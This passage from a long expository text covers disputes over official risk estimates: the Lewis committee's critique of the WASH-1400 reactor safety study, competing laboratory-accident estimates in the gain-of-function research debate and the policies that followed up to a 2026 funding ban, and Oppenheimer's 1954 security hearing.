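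√(10⁻¹² × 10⁻⁶) = 10⁻⁹.

Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of this procedure "boggles the mind". The low figure was absurd, and nothing showed that the truth lay midway between the two on this scale. An ordinary average would have been about 5 × 10⁻⁷, 500 times higher.

They preferred to start from experience. NRC staff knew of one shutdown system that had turned out not to work during a test, at a reactor in Germany, in 659 reactor-years of operation. With monthly tests, such a fault would go unnoticed for about two weeks on average. The chance that the system would be out of order when needed was therefore roughly

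1/659 × 2/52 ≈ 6 × 10⁻⁵,

or four to five times the study's estimate. A single failure is thin evidence, but at least it happened to a real reactor.

The group found many other weaknesses. Rasmussen's team had examined two reactors in detail and applied the results to 98 others without allowing for the extra uncertainty. Lewis and colleagues were not convinced that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by people added as little to the risk as Rasmussen's team claimed. But Lewis's group also found reasons to think the study overstated the danger. Rasmussen's team had given operators no credit for improvising, as they had during a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, and had deliberately made many cautious assumptions.

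The group could not tell whether the risk of a core melt was higher or lower than the study's figure, but it was sure that the true uncertainty was much greater than a factor of five. Lewis said the same on television, in The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, and added that he thought Rasmussen agreed.

The group included both critics and defenders of the study, but it took a side on some disputes instead of compromising. It rejected the complaint that the study relied on subjective probabilities. It considered them necessary and pointed out that racetrack odds are also opinions and are remarkably accurate over time. It found that another much-criticised practice, fitting nearly all the data to one type of curve, probably caused errors of no more than a factor of two or three.

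It also criticised how both sides had behaved. Rasmussen's staff had ignored or evaded some good comments on the draft, and the report was so "inscrutable" that reviewers could hardly follow a calculation through it. Some NRC staff had developed a "siege mentality". But a "peer comment" on reactor safety had come to mean "anything written by anybody to anybody asserting anything about anything", and the good criticisms were lost among the rest.

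Von Hippel signed the report but added a footnote. He doubted that the study's method of calculation could give high confidence that the chance of a core melt was well below the limit set by experience. There had been no melts in 659 reactor-years, so the 3/*n* rule that applied to recombinant organisms puts that limit at about 1 in 220 per reactor-year, some 90 times the study's estimate.

In *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, the electricity industry's research institute agreed with the Lewis group on most issues, but argued that the study's results were probably too pessimistic and, at worst, understated the risk by less than a factor of four. The two sides now agreed on most of the method's faults. They still disagreed about whether the risk was higher or lower than the study's figure, but this was a much narrower dispute than the one in the newspaper advertisements.

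### From the withdrawal to Three Mile Island

NRC chairman Hendrie (1979) sent Udall and two other committee chairmen a new policy statement on 18 January 1979. The NRC withdrew "any explicit or implicit past endorsement" of the study's Executive Summary and no longer regarded its estimate of the overall risk as reliable. It accepted that the peer review had been inadequate. It also told its staff to send the Lewis report to every known recipient of the study and to find out which past decisions had relied on the study's numbers. Brookhaven's managers later did much less to correct the flawed assurance about their collider.

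The NRC kept the method and gave its staff until 30 June to write procedures for using it properly. Before that deadline, on 28 March, a fault at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania stopped the normal supply of water to one reactor's steam generators. A relief valve then stuck open and let cooling water escape. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. The containment building held, and little radiation escaped.

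Rasmussen's team had found that disturbances in normal operation, small coolant leaks and human error all contributed substantially to the risk of a reactor accident. All three occurred together at Three Mile Island. Six months before that accident, Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC gave these dangers too little weight in its research and rules. The argument over the summary's comparisons may have distracted people from these findings, which were the most useful part of Rasmussen's study.

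The accident is weaker evidence about the study's central estimate, a 1 in 20,000 chance of a core melt per reactor-year. If that estimate was right, the chance of at least one melt in 659 reactor-years was about 3%. If the true rate was five times higher, at the top of the study's range, the chance was about 15%. The accident therefore suggests that the estimate was too low, but one partial melt cannot show by how much. It is better evidence for the Lewis group's main finding, that nobody should have relied on the estimate, and for von Hippel's footnote.

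### Why the review happened and the court did not

Nobody could veto the Lewis review. The NRC was responsible for the study, was under pressure from Udall for answers, and could appoint whomever it liked. Perpich needed the consent of two hostile parties, and each refused when that seemed to its advantage. Mazur had even less power, since he could only write letters. The fusion review also fits this explanation, because one agency controlled both the procedure and the money.

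Much less was also at stake in the reactor safety review. The reviewers could damage a document's reputation, but reactors kept running while they worked, and nobody was asking them whether the country should build more. A science court in Minnesota might have stopped the cooperatives' power line, or given official approval to towers that the farmers would have fought anyway. This difference is one reason Field advises people to try new procedures first where the stakes are small. That advice doesn't much help an official facing a possible catastrophe, because the stakes are large from the start.

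The Lewis group also had the advantage of something definite to criticise. Rasmussen's team had published its calculations, though obscurely, so a critic could point to the square root and a defender had to justify it or abandon it. In New York no such text existed until Mazur asked for one. Most of what he achieved came from making Marino and Becker write down a claim that their opponents could attack, which no more required a courtroom than the reactor review did.

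A hearing would have added public cross-examination. The seven reviewers settled their differences in a joint report, which doesn't show how hard von Hippel and Loewenstein pressed each other or what either gave up. The main visible sign of disagreement is von Hippel's one-sentence footnote. An official who read only the main text would have missed the most serious doubt about using the method to prove that reactors were safe.

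The Nuclear Regulatory Commission changed how it handled its next big risk estimate. In April 1989 it issued a draft of a successor to WASH-1400, covering five plants, and ordered a peer review of the draft's methods and conclusions.

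## Pausing the work and commissioning an assessment: gain-of-function research

American reactors kept running while the Lewis group reviewed the estimate of their risk. In October 2014, by contrast, the US government stopped funding some gain-of-function research before commissioning an assessment of the danger, and promised to set a policy afterwards. Gain-of-function research here means experiments that may make a pathogen more transmissible or more harmful. By January 2015, scientists on the two sides had used the same accident records to reach risk estimates that differed by a factor of about 40 million.

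### The ferret papers

In September 2011 Ron Fouchier, a virologist at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, told a conference in Malta that his team had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread between ferrets, which flu researchers commonly use as stand-ins for people. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who had laboratories in Wisconsin and Tokyo, had a similar result, and *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity* reports that the US government funded both teams. H5N1 had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not pass from person to person. Fouchier called his virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make".

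The two teams sent their papers to *Science* and *Nature*. Officials asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the government on legitimate biological research that someone could misuse, whether the journals should publish them. The board had no power to stop publication. In December 2011 it recommended leaving out details that would help someone repeat the work to cause harm. The following March it reviewed revised versions and changed its mind. Epstein (2025), in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, reports that the members voted unanimously to publish one paper in full and 12 to 6 to publish the other.

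New information seems to explain part of this reversal. Michael Imperiale, a member of the board, said that Fouchier's first version had led members to believe that the virus killed ferrets that caught it through the air. In fact, none of the six that caught it that way had died, though with so few animals the true death rate could still be as high as 46%, at the usual 95% confidence. Imperiale was also surprised to learn that the virus spread less readily than seasonal flu.

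The board had considered only whether to publish. The virologists themselves took up the larger questions of whether anyone should do such experiments and what would happen if the virus escaped. In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues announced a 60-day moratorium on work that would make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals. The moratorium lasted a year, and the virologists decided when to end it, as the biologists who halted recombinant DNA work in 1974 had done.

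The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) followed in February 2013 with seven conditions for funding such work on H5N1. Epstein, a policy analyst at RAND, thinks the most important was the first, which he calls the "No Blue Sky" principle and which requires that nature be able to produce the virus. Studying a virus that would never arise outside a laboratory protects people only from an accident in the laboratory that made it.

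Accidents soon became the main worry. In 2014 the government's leading laboratories admitted that they had mistakenly shipped live anthrax, contaminated a mild flu virus with H5N1, and kept forgotten vials of smallpox for 35 years. None of these lapses involved an enhanced virus, but they happened in laboratories that should have been among the safest in the country. A group of scientists called the Cambridge Working Group asked the government to curtail the creation of potential pandemic viruses until a quantitative assessment was complete. A rival group, Scientists for Science, which included Fouchier and Kawaoka, answered that researchers could do the work safely and that its benefits were hard to predict.

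On 17 October 2014 the White House announced a "pause" in federal funding for projects that scientists could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or more transmissible through the air, in mammals. The pause would last until the government had completed a "robust and broad deliberative process" and adopted a new policy.

### One accident record and two estimates

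The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby, a specialist in health security, published the best-known alarming estimate in 2014. They used infections that American laboratories had reported to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) between 2004 and 2010. An average of 292 laboratories had worked with the most closely regulated germs over those seven years, which makes 2,044 laboratory-years. Four workers had caught infections in laboratories at biosafety level 3, the second strictest of four levels, so the rate was

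4 / 2,044 ≈ 0.2% per laboratory-year.

Lipsitch and Inglesby then put the chance that an infected worker would start an uncontrolled outbreak at between 5% and 60%. Multiplying the two gives a chance of about 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 850 per laboratory-year. Papers on this side of the debate assumed that a pandemic would infect 24–38% of the world's seven billion people and kill 1–60% of those infected. The death toll would then be between 17 million and 1.6 billion.

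In *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, Fouchier (2015) used the same record to calculate the risk for his own laboratory, where ten people had access. He concluded that an infection there would spread to anyone else less than once in 33 billion years, and compared that figure with the Earth's age of 5 billion years.

The two estimates lead to very different decisions. If a pandemic killed 1.6 billion people, the top of the critics' range would imply nearly two million expected deaths a year from a single laboratory. Fouchier's figure would imply about one expected death every 20 years.

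Comparing the top of the critics' range with Fouchier's upper limit gives a gap of about 40 million. It is the product of eight changes that Fouchier made:

| Stage | What Fouchier changed | Risk divided by | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infection | Counted only infections with viruses, of which there were none, as "less than 1" instead of 4 | 4 | The CDC record |
| Infection | 10 people with access instead of an average of 34 | 3.4 | Head counts |
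| Infection | Sealed cabinets, training, working in pairs | 10 | Assumed |
| Infection | Vaccinated staff | 2.9 | Measured: 65% protection against flu in healthy adults |
| Infection | Antiviral drugs after any exposure | 5 | Measured: about 80% protection |
| Spread | Vaccinated and treated people give off less virus | 100 | Assumed |
| Spread | Quarantine cuts contacts from about 100 to one at most | 100 | Contacts measured, success of quarantine assumed |
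| Spread | The virus passes less easily between people than pandemic flu | 2 | Assumed, from ferret experiments |

The five changes to the chance of infection multiply to about 2,000, and the three changes to the chance of spread multiply to 20,000.

The gap can also be split according to the quality of the evidence. The four changes based on counts or clinical studies account for a factor of about 200, and the assumed ones for about 200,000. If only the first four are applied, again starting from the top of the critics' range, the risk at Fouchier's laboratory is about one escape in 170,000 years. If the resulting pandemic killed 17 million people, that would still mean about 100 expected deaths a year. The case for calling the risk negligible therefore depended on the assumed factors, which nobody had measured.

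Fouchier wrote that the size of the benefit from his laboratory's equipment and training "is not known", and that he assumed it was at least a factor of ten. He considered his figures conservative and expected the government's assessment to produce better ones. Some of his precautions were unusual. His staff handled the virus only through gloves fixed to airtight boxes, and their antibody levels were about 25 times what doctors generally regard as protective against seasonal flu. He also reported no recorded infections in a decade of such experiments, and noted that natural flu pandemics occur about every 30 years.

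### What zero accidents can show

Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), in their *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*, objected to nearly every row of that table. Their clearest objection was to the first row, where Fouchier derived a rate of less than 1 in 2,044 from zero viral infections.

They answered with the 3/*N* rule, the same one that limits the accident rate for recombinant organisms and for reactor cores. If the true chance of an infection is *p* per laboratory-year, and *p* is small, the chance of seeing none in *N* years is about e^(−*pN*). The rule finds the *p* that would still produce a clean record 5% of the time:

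e^(−*pN*) = 0.05, so *pN* ≈ 3, and *p* ≈ 3/*N*.

The upper limit for Fouchier's record is 3/2,044, or about 1 in 680. The critics' original figure was 4/2,044, or 1 in 511. Leaving out the bacterial infections therefore lowers the upper limit by a factor of only 1.3, not the 4 that Fouchier claimed. Even 1.3 overstates the reduction, because he left out the bacterial infections but still counted the years worked in bacterial laboratories.

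Lipsitch and Inglesby thought a better measure was the number of infections per hour worked. Laboratories run by one of NIH's institutes had recorded three infections in 634,500 hours of work at biosafety level 3. That is about a 1% risk of infection for each person working 2,000 hours, roughly a full-time year. Before allowing for any of his special precautions, Fouchier had put the risk below 1 in 70,000 per person per year, more than 600 times lower. The difference arises partly because the CDC counted everyone who had permission to enter a laboratory, however rarely they went in.

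They called the factor of ten for equipment and training "arbitrary", though they agreed that such precautions deserved some credit and wanted impartial assessors to decide how much. They also accused Fouchier of double counting. He had divided the 0.2% rate to account for vaccines and prompt treatment, but many workers in the CDC record had received these too, so the rate already reflected some of that protection.

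On spread, they estimated that vaccination and drugs would make an infected worker perhaps 5 to 8 times less infectious, where Fouchier had assumed 100 times. But nearly all the protection at this stage depends on somebody noticing the infection. Suppose that one infection in ten goes unnoticed, and that treatment and quarantine cut the chance of spread 10,000-fold in the other nine. The overall chance of spread, compared with having no precautions at all, is then

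(0.1 × 1) + (0.9 × 1/10,000) ≈ 0.1.

The protection has fallen from a factor of 10,000 to a factor of ten. Better quarantine would hardly help, since almost all the remaining risk comes from infections that nobody notices. In three of the recent accidents at the CDC, staff sent dangerous material out of the secure laboratory because they believed it was harmless. Vaccinating and closely monitoring laboratory staff, as Fouchier did, would not have protected people in another building.

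Lipsitch and Inglesby ended by saying that the chance of a mistake in Fouchier's argument was far larger than the risk he had calculated. Ord and colleagues had made the same point about model error in the case of colliders.

The critics made the stronger case in this exchange, but it did not establish that their own estimate was right. They had applied an average for many laboratories, mostly handling other germs, to one with unusually strong precautions, and the range of 5–60% for spread was very wide. The exchange did identify the two measurable facts that an official most needed to know, which were how often workers in such laboratories become infected and how many of those infections go unnoticed.

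### A safer virus is a less useful one

Fouchier's last factor divided the risk by two because, he argued, a virus adapted to ferrets would probably spread less well between people. Lipsitch and Inglesby answered that scientists had justified the experiments as a way to learn which natural viruses might cause a human pandemic. If the ferret results were a poor guide to people, both the risk and the benefit of the experiments were smaller.

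In their example, a quarter of the viruses made this way are dangerous to people and the rest are weakened. The risk would then be a quarter of the original estimate, which they still considered exceptionally high. But health officials who used the results to identify threatening viruses would be wrong three times in four. The CDC had sent teams to Cambodia because viruses there carried mutations found in ferret experiments, though nobody knew whether those viruses were more dangerous than others. The 2009 pandemic virus lacked one of the mutations that the CDC treated as a warning sign.

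Fouchier answered that researchers use mice to study immunity without assuming that mice and people respond alike, and that they must check any animal result before applying it to humans. This is a reasonable defence of the experiments as basic science, but a weaker defence of risking a pandemic, because the benefit is further off if results must first be checked, and it may never come.

Lipsitch and Galvani (2014) made a related argument about alternatives in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*. They appealed to the Nuremberg Code, the rules for medical research drawn up after the Second World War. On their reading, researchers may endanger human life only for benefits that outweigh the danger and that no safer method could provide. By that standard, an assessor would have to consider the experiments' benefits and the safer alternatives as well as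 the risk.

### The assessment by Gryphon Scientific

NIH hired a private company, Gryphon Scientific, to do the assessment. According to a draft report by the NSABB (2016), the board wrote the framework for the study and NIH used it to oversee the contractor. But NIH also funded the disputed research, including Fouchier's. NIH separately commissioned an ethics paper, *Gain-of-Function Research*.

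Rocco Casagrande, who led Gryphon's study, presented the results to the board in January 2016. Casagrande (2016), in *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research*, describes eight months of work on three questions: accidents, deliberate misuse, and benefits. For accidents, Gryphon multiplied three quantities:

risk = chance of an infection outside containment × chance that the outbreak escapes local control × harm from a global outbreak.

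It estimated the first with fault trees, the method Rasmussen's team had used for reactors, and the other two with models of how epidemics grow. It also interviewed laboratory workers, safety staff and public health officials to fill gaps in the published data.

Gryphon's staff also collected the published arguments for and against the research, contacted the people who had made them, and tried to confirm or refute each argument. Mazur had tried to do something similar in the power-line dispute.

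The central results were comparisons. The chance of a laboratory infection with each type of virus, relative to seasonal flu, came out as follows:

| Virus | Relative chance of a laboratory infection | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Seasonal flu (biosafety level 2) | 1 | by definition |
| Pandemic flu (level 3) | 0.10 | 0.07–0.15 |
| Bird flu (level 3) | 0.43, mostly infections of wild birds | 0.21–0.90 |
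| SARS (level 3) | 0.03 | 0.02–0.04 |
| MERS (level 3) | 0.01 | 0.006–0.02 |

Gryphon found that most enhancements would leave a virus less dangerous to the world than the 1918 flu. The exception was a flu virus that spread as well as a pandemic strain and killed at least 5% of those infected, which would be worse than any natural strain yet identified. This finding helped separate a small class of worrying experiments from the much larger group that people had also been calling gain-of-function research.

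Some results suited neither side. Casagrande concluded that theft or sabotage deserved as much attention as accidents, because a person infected secretly would not be under medical observation. Such an act would add as much risk as accidents did even if it happened only once in 50 to 200 years. But he saw little remaining danger in publishing flu research methods, since researchers had already published most of them. He found that some coronavirus experiments were critical for developing treatments, while other methods could sometimes replace the rest.

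### Why Gryphon avoided absolute numbers

Gryphon could compare viruses without knowing how often people make mistakes. Somebody overfills a tube equally often whatever is in it. If *a* is the rate of such mistakes, and *s* and *h* are the chance that one leads to an outbreak and the harm that follows, then the ratio of the risk from an enhanced virus to that from a natural one is

(*a* × *s*₁ × *h*₁) / (*a* × *s*₀ × *h*₀) = (*s*₁ × *h*₁) / (*s*₀ × *h*₀).

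The unknown *a* cancels out. The team said it could not responsibly give absolute rates of infection because very little data existed on human reliability in biology laboratories.

The assessment mostly set aside absolute numbers and reported relative risks, which was honest and probably the best use of the data available. But an official deciding whether to fund an experiment needs to know the absolute risk, because whether a tenfold increase is tolerable depends on how large the risk was to begin with. Fouchier and his critics disagreed about the absolute numbers, so the assessment could not settle their dispute. It could not settle the dispute over ferrets either. Casagrande said it was impossible to translate greater spread between caged ferrets into a particular rate of spread in a city.

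Gryphon's December 2015 draft did contain one absolute estimate, that about 100 laboratories, mostly working on seasonal flu, might cause a pandemic once every 750 to 5,000 years. The team knew of no infections in these laboratories over 20 years, but assumed for the calculation that three had occurred unnoticed. Klotz (2015), in *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific's Report*, called the three infections a guess. Three is also the upper limit under the 3/*N* rule for 2,000 laboratory-years with no known infections.

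Klotz, a critic of the research at an arms control organisation, used Gryphon's figures to do the calculation it had avoided. Three infections in 2,000 laboratory-years is a rate of 0.0015. He multiplied this by 0.03, Gryphon's relative figure for a SARS laboratory, and by 0.004, its chance that a laboratory infection with seasonal flu leads to a pandemic:

0.0015 × 0.03 × 0.004 = 1.8 × 10⁻⁷ per laboratory-year.

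That is about one in 5.6 million. Klotz assumed that the resulting pandemic would kill 90 million people, or about 16 expected deaths for each laboratory-year. He wrote that no ethics board would approve a study with that many expected deaths. He suspected that the real figure was 50 times higher, because a single infected worker could start a pandemic without the intermediate step in Gryphon's model.

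Klotz's result is roughly 500 times below the bottom of Lipsitch and Inglesby's range and 6,000 times above Fouchier's limit. He combined accident rates for SARS with rates of spread for seasonal flu and applied them to an altered bird flu, so his result does not settle which side was right. It mainly shows that an official could have had a rough absolute estimate with its assumptions stated, and that even a figure far lower than the critics' might justify refusing the work.

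Klotz also complained that reviewers had less than a month to comment on a report of about a thousand pages that often gave no source for its numbers. The Lewis group had spent a year on the reactor study.

### From a number to a set of criteria

Gryphon delivered its final report in April 2016, and the NSABB made its recommendations in May. The board did not set an acceptable level of risk. It proposed extra review for any experiment that scientists could reasonably expect to produce a pathogen both highly transmissible and highly virulent, whatever organism they started with. This was the one combination of traits that Gryphon had singled out.

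Such a project would have to meet eight conditions. For example, the pathogen had to be one that could arise in nature, there had to be no safer method that was equally good, and the potential benefits had to justify the risks. Epstein points out that the board did not require those benefits to be specific or likely. A hope of learning something useful might then seem to justify almost any risk, although the requirement that the pathogen could arise in nature limited this.

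Some researchers objected that nobody can anticipate the result of an experiment, since otherwise there would be no need to do it. Epstein replies that a review held after the experiment comes too late to prevent an accident. He is right, but a review held beforehand relies heavily on the judgment of whoever predicts the result.

In January 2017 the White House issued guidance based on the board's conditions. In December HHS adopted its own version, the P3CO framework, and lifted its moratorium, which had lasted a little over three years. A department-level group, above the funding agency, would review risky proposals. This gave some protection against an agency approving its own favourite projects, but the agency still decided which proposals to send for review.

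It sent very few. Epstein counts four in seven years:

| Year of review | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 2018 | Two projects frozen since 2014 approved, with changes |
| 2019 | One project funded only for the parts that raised no concern |
| 2024 | One project refused |

People who had helped write the policy were surprised that it covered so few projects. In a survey of biosafety staff, 63 of 361 said that their institutions did research that might create an enhanced pandemic pathogen. Some of them probably misunderstood the definition, and several may have worked at the same institution. But if even a fraction were right, the framework was missing most of the work it was meant to cover. The guidance had also exempted surveillance and vaccine development, although the NSABB had wanted to keep that work subject to review if it produced a dangerous enough pathogen.

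Critics also complained that HHS kept its reviewers anonymous, so outsiders could not check who had approved a project or whether the reviewers had a stake in it. In 2023 the NSABB asked for more openness. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported in The New York Times that Lipsitch was still disappointed by how little the government would tell the public.

The best-known dispute about the framework concerned a project that never reached the reviewers. NIH funded work on bat coronaviruses at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, in the Chinese city where the COVID-19 pandemic began. NIH decided that neither the moratorium nor the later framework applied, but required the researchers to stop and report if an altered virus grew more than ten times as well as the original.

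At a Senate hearing in July 2021, Senator Rand Paul insisted that this was gain-of-function research, and Anthony Fauci, who led the NIH institute responsible, insisted it was not. Epstein thinks Paul meant any work that made a virus more harmful, while Fauci meant work that required the special review. NIH says the viruses in the project were too different from the pandemic virus to have produced it. Five years after the pandemic began, Epstein found no definitive evidence for either a laboratory or a natural origin.

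### The order of 2025 and the ban of 2026

In May 2024 the government issued a broader policy, due to take effect a year later. It removed the exemptions for surveillance and vaccines and covered viruses that cause moderate as well as severe disease. Lipsitch gave it an A minus. To Epstein's surprise, it also dropped the "No Blue Sky" principle.

President Donald Trump superseded this policy on 5 May 2025, the day before it was due to begin, with an executive order that suspended federal funding for potentially dangerous gain-of-function research and called for new rules. According to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, Lipsitch cautiously supported the order, while other scientists feared that its vague wording would stop useful, low-risk work.

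The deadlines passed without a policy. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had briefly advised NIH on the drafts, told Reason (2025) that the delay was "very disappointing". The suspension meanwhile halted 40 projects. About half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable, according to *Why New US Rules on High-Risk Pathogen Research Are Controversial* on the Chinese news site Huxiu (2026).

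The White House released the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) on 28 July, though the document is dated 20 July. The policy prohibits federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research. The ban covers work that aims at, achieves or carries a substantial risk of one of seven outcomes, such as making an agent more harmful or more transmissible, or recreating an extinct one, and that could cause "significant negative societal consequences".

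Work that might meet this definition goes to a new independent review body, which checks that it does not. The policy answers several of the complaints about the 2017 framework:

- The body must publish its members' names and confirm that they have no conflicts of interest.
- It must report its recommendations to the public every year.
- Scientists must state in writing whether their work might be dangerous, and the body may audit up to a quarter of those who say it is not.
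- Scientists and institutions that break the rules may lose federal money for biology for up to five years.

Agencies had 90 days, until 18 October 2026, to set up the body. The 2025 suspension continues until the body exists and the agencies have issued their guidance. The ban covers only federal money, and the administration says that stopping privately funded work would need a new law.

### Objections and replies

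The American Society for Microbiology, now called ASM, said the policy would weaken the country's ability to deal with infectious diseases. Its strategy chief, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP that the government should pay for safer facilities and training instead of prohibiting research (*Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, 2026). Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins, thought the policy was meant to scare scientists away from infectious disease research in general.

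Lipsitch said that the ways officials could apply the new rules "range from too permissive to too restrictive", according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. The rules put no numbers on "substantial risk" or "significant" consequences, and a footnote directs officials to weigh possible medical benefits against the harm. Officials can therefore interpret the rules to permit or forbid an experiment, depending on their inclination.

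Jay Bhattacharya, the director of NIH, made the supporters' case in a newspaper article, writing that some categories of research are "too risky to pursue" (quoted in Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers*, 2026). In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), he emphasised independent review and strong enforcement. The policy also states that it does not prohibit the development of essential medical products. This partly answers ASM, but it helps less with basic research whose medical use is still unknown.

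Bhattacharya also called basing the policy on risk rather than a list of pathogens a "paradigm shift". Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, likewise describes the policy as replacing rules based on a limited list. This is only partly right. Older rules on misuse did have such lists, but in 2016 the NSABB proposed a definition based on a pathogen's properties, and the 2017 framework used it. The new elements are the ban, the wider scope and the penalties.

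### Whether evidence or office-holders changed the outcome

Very little new evidence on the central dispute appeared between 2015 and 2026. No one published a reliable rate of infection for laboratories like Fouchier's, or showed how many infections go unnoticed. If officials had based their decision on that evidence, it should have changed little over those years.

The pandemic showed that a virus that kills a small proportion of those it infects can disrupt the whole world. For that reason, the NSABB recommended in 2023 that reviewers also consider moderately virulent pathogens. This evidence probably explains much of the tightening in 2024. It is a good reason to review more experiments, but it does not show how often laboratories have accidents, and neither does the origin of COVID-19, which is uncertain.

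The arrival of new office-holders better explains the step from review to prohibition. Bhattacharya had promised strong oversight at his confirmation hearing, and the order came within four months of the new administration taking office. But the change of president is not the whole explanation either, because HHS had lifted the moratorium in December 2017, during Trump's first term. In the years between the two decisions, many people came to suspect that the COVID-19 pandemic had started in a laboratory, and that suspicion changed the politics even though no one had confirmed it.

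The ban also moves the burden of proof. Under the 2017 framework, a dangerous experiment could go ahead if reviewers found that its benefits justified the risk, whereas a scientist must now satisfy reviewers that the experiment is not of the dangerous kind. Because there is so little data on accidents, this change may affect the outcome of more cases than any estimate of risk does.

Better data on laboratory accidents may become available. In 2015, Lipsitch and Inglesby asked for fuller accident reports, sorted by biosafety level. In August 2026, a month after the ban, NIH (2026) proposed that the institutions it supports report every confirmed or possible laboratory infection, and every incident at the two highest biosafety levels. The draft would cover natural germs as well as engineered ones. To calculate a rate from these reports, someone would also have to count the hours people work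 in those laboratories.

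## What happens to the experts who object

Fouchier and Lipsitch both had setbacks in the dispute over gain-of-function research, but they kept their posts and went on publishing. Other experts who disputed an official risk judgment have fared worse. An institution that cannot or will not answer an objection may take away the objector's access to secret information, cut their staff or hold the vote without them. These measures settle what the institution does next, but they don't show whether the objector was right. They also serve as a warning to anyone else who is thinking of speaking up.

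### Oppenheimer's advice becomes a charge

In early 1950 Truman rejected the General Advisory Committee's advice against the hydrogen bomb. By the end of 1953 Robert Oppenheimer had left the committee but was still under contract as a consultant to the Atomic Energy Commission. The commission's chairman was now Lewis Strauss, who had pressed for the bomb in 1949.

In November William Borden, a former chief of staff of the congressional committee on atomic energy, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was "more probably than not" a Soviet agent. President Eisenhower ordered a "blank wall" between Oppenheimer and secret information. On 21 December Strauss and the commission's general manager, Kenneth Nichols, gave Oppenheimer a day to choose between ending his contract quietly and contesting the suspension of his clearance. He contested it. *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer* (Polenberg, 2002)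 reprints much of the record of what followed.

Nichols's letter of charges had 24 items. The first 23 concerned Communist friends, relatives and causes, mostly from before 1943. The last concerned the hydrogen bomb and contained two allegations. One was that Oppenheimer had opposed the weapon on moral, technical and political grounds, which was advice the commission had asked him for. The other, which would have been misconduct if true, was that he had obstructed the programme after Truman approved it, by talking scientists out of joining and by sending the 1949 report to senior staff at Los Alamos to turn them against it.

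A board of three heard the case in April and May 1954: Gordon Gray, a university president; Thomas Morgan, a retired industrialist; and Ward Evans, a chemist. The hearing's format was much like the one Kantrowitz later proposed, but Roger Robb, the trial lawyer Strauss had hired to present the case, had most of the advantages. He spent a week with the board while its members read FBI files the defence never saw. Oppenheimer's lawyers had no security clearance and had to leave the room four times. The FBI also tapped Oppenheimer's telephone and passed information about his dealings with his lawyers to Strauss, who gave it to Robb.

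### Cross-examining the 1949 report

Oppenheimer told the board that he and the other advisers had opposed only a crash programme. Robb reminded him that the annex he had signed said a super bomb "should never be produced", and asked whether that meant only a crash programme. Oppenheimer answered, "No. It opposed the program." He explained that the advisers had later told the commission their opposition could not be permanent, and that the United States could hardly have held back if it learned an enemy was building the weapon.

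This was a fair question, and Acheson's committee should have asked it in the winter of 1949. The six advisers who signed that annex had not had to tell officials whether "never" still applied if the Soviets went ahead. Robb got an answer four years later, too late to inform the decision about the bomb, and Nichols then used the exchange as evidence that Oppenheimer was untruthful.

Robb also successfully challenged Oppenheimer's testimony about Glenn Seaborg, the adviser who had missed the 1949 meeting. Extracts in Time's *The Oppenheimer Case* show Oppenheimer testifying that Seaborg was in Sweden and that "there was no communication with him". Later that day Robb produced the letter that Seaborg had sent Oppenheimer two weeks before the meeting, which came from files Oppenheimer had returned to the commission. Oppenheimer said he had forgotten the letter, and conceded that the committee's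 report did not mention Seaborg's views.

The omission mattered because Truman's officials had heard that the scientists were unanimous, although the ninth scientist was leaning the other way. It is much weaker evidence that Oppenheimer was dishonest in 1954. As Evans pointed out, Oppenheimer would have known that the government had the letter, so lying about it would have been foolish.

Gray got a more useful answer by asking, more gently, when Oppenheimer's moral objection to the hydrogen bomb had become strong, given that he had worked on the idea during the war. Oppenheimer replied that it became strong once he realised that the United States was likely to use any weapon it had. This judgment about American governments explains better than anything in the 1949 report why a physicist might explore a weapon and then advise against building it.

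### A verdict with changing grounds

Both the board and the commission decided against Oppenheimer, but for different reasons.

| Who | Was he loyal? | His conduct over the hydrogen bomb | Main grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray and Morgan, 27 May | Yes | "Disturbing" | Disregard for security, openness to influence, the hydrogen bomb, lack of candour |
| Evans, dissenting | Yes | Did not hinder the programme | The commission had cleared him in 1947 on nearly the same facts |
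| Nichols, 12 June | No direct evidence that he was not | Relevant only to his truthfulness | Communist ties, false statements, disregard for security |
| Strauss, Zuckert and Campbell, 29 June | Did not say | He was entitled to his opinion | "Fundamental defects" of character, and his associations |
| Murray, 29 June | No | Not a ground | Disobeying security rules |
| Smyth, dissenting | Yes | An "untarnished" record | He had never revealed a secret |

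The board rejected the charges of obstruction. It found that Oppenheimer had not urged scientists to stay away from the project, and that the commission itself had ordered the report sent to Los Alamos. Gray and Morgan still faulted him for not giving the programme "enthusiastic support" after Truman approved it. Oppenheimer's lawyer, Lloyd Garrison, asked how any scientist could risk advising the government if a security board might later measure his enthusiasm.

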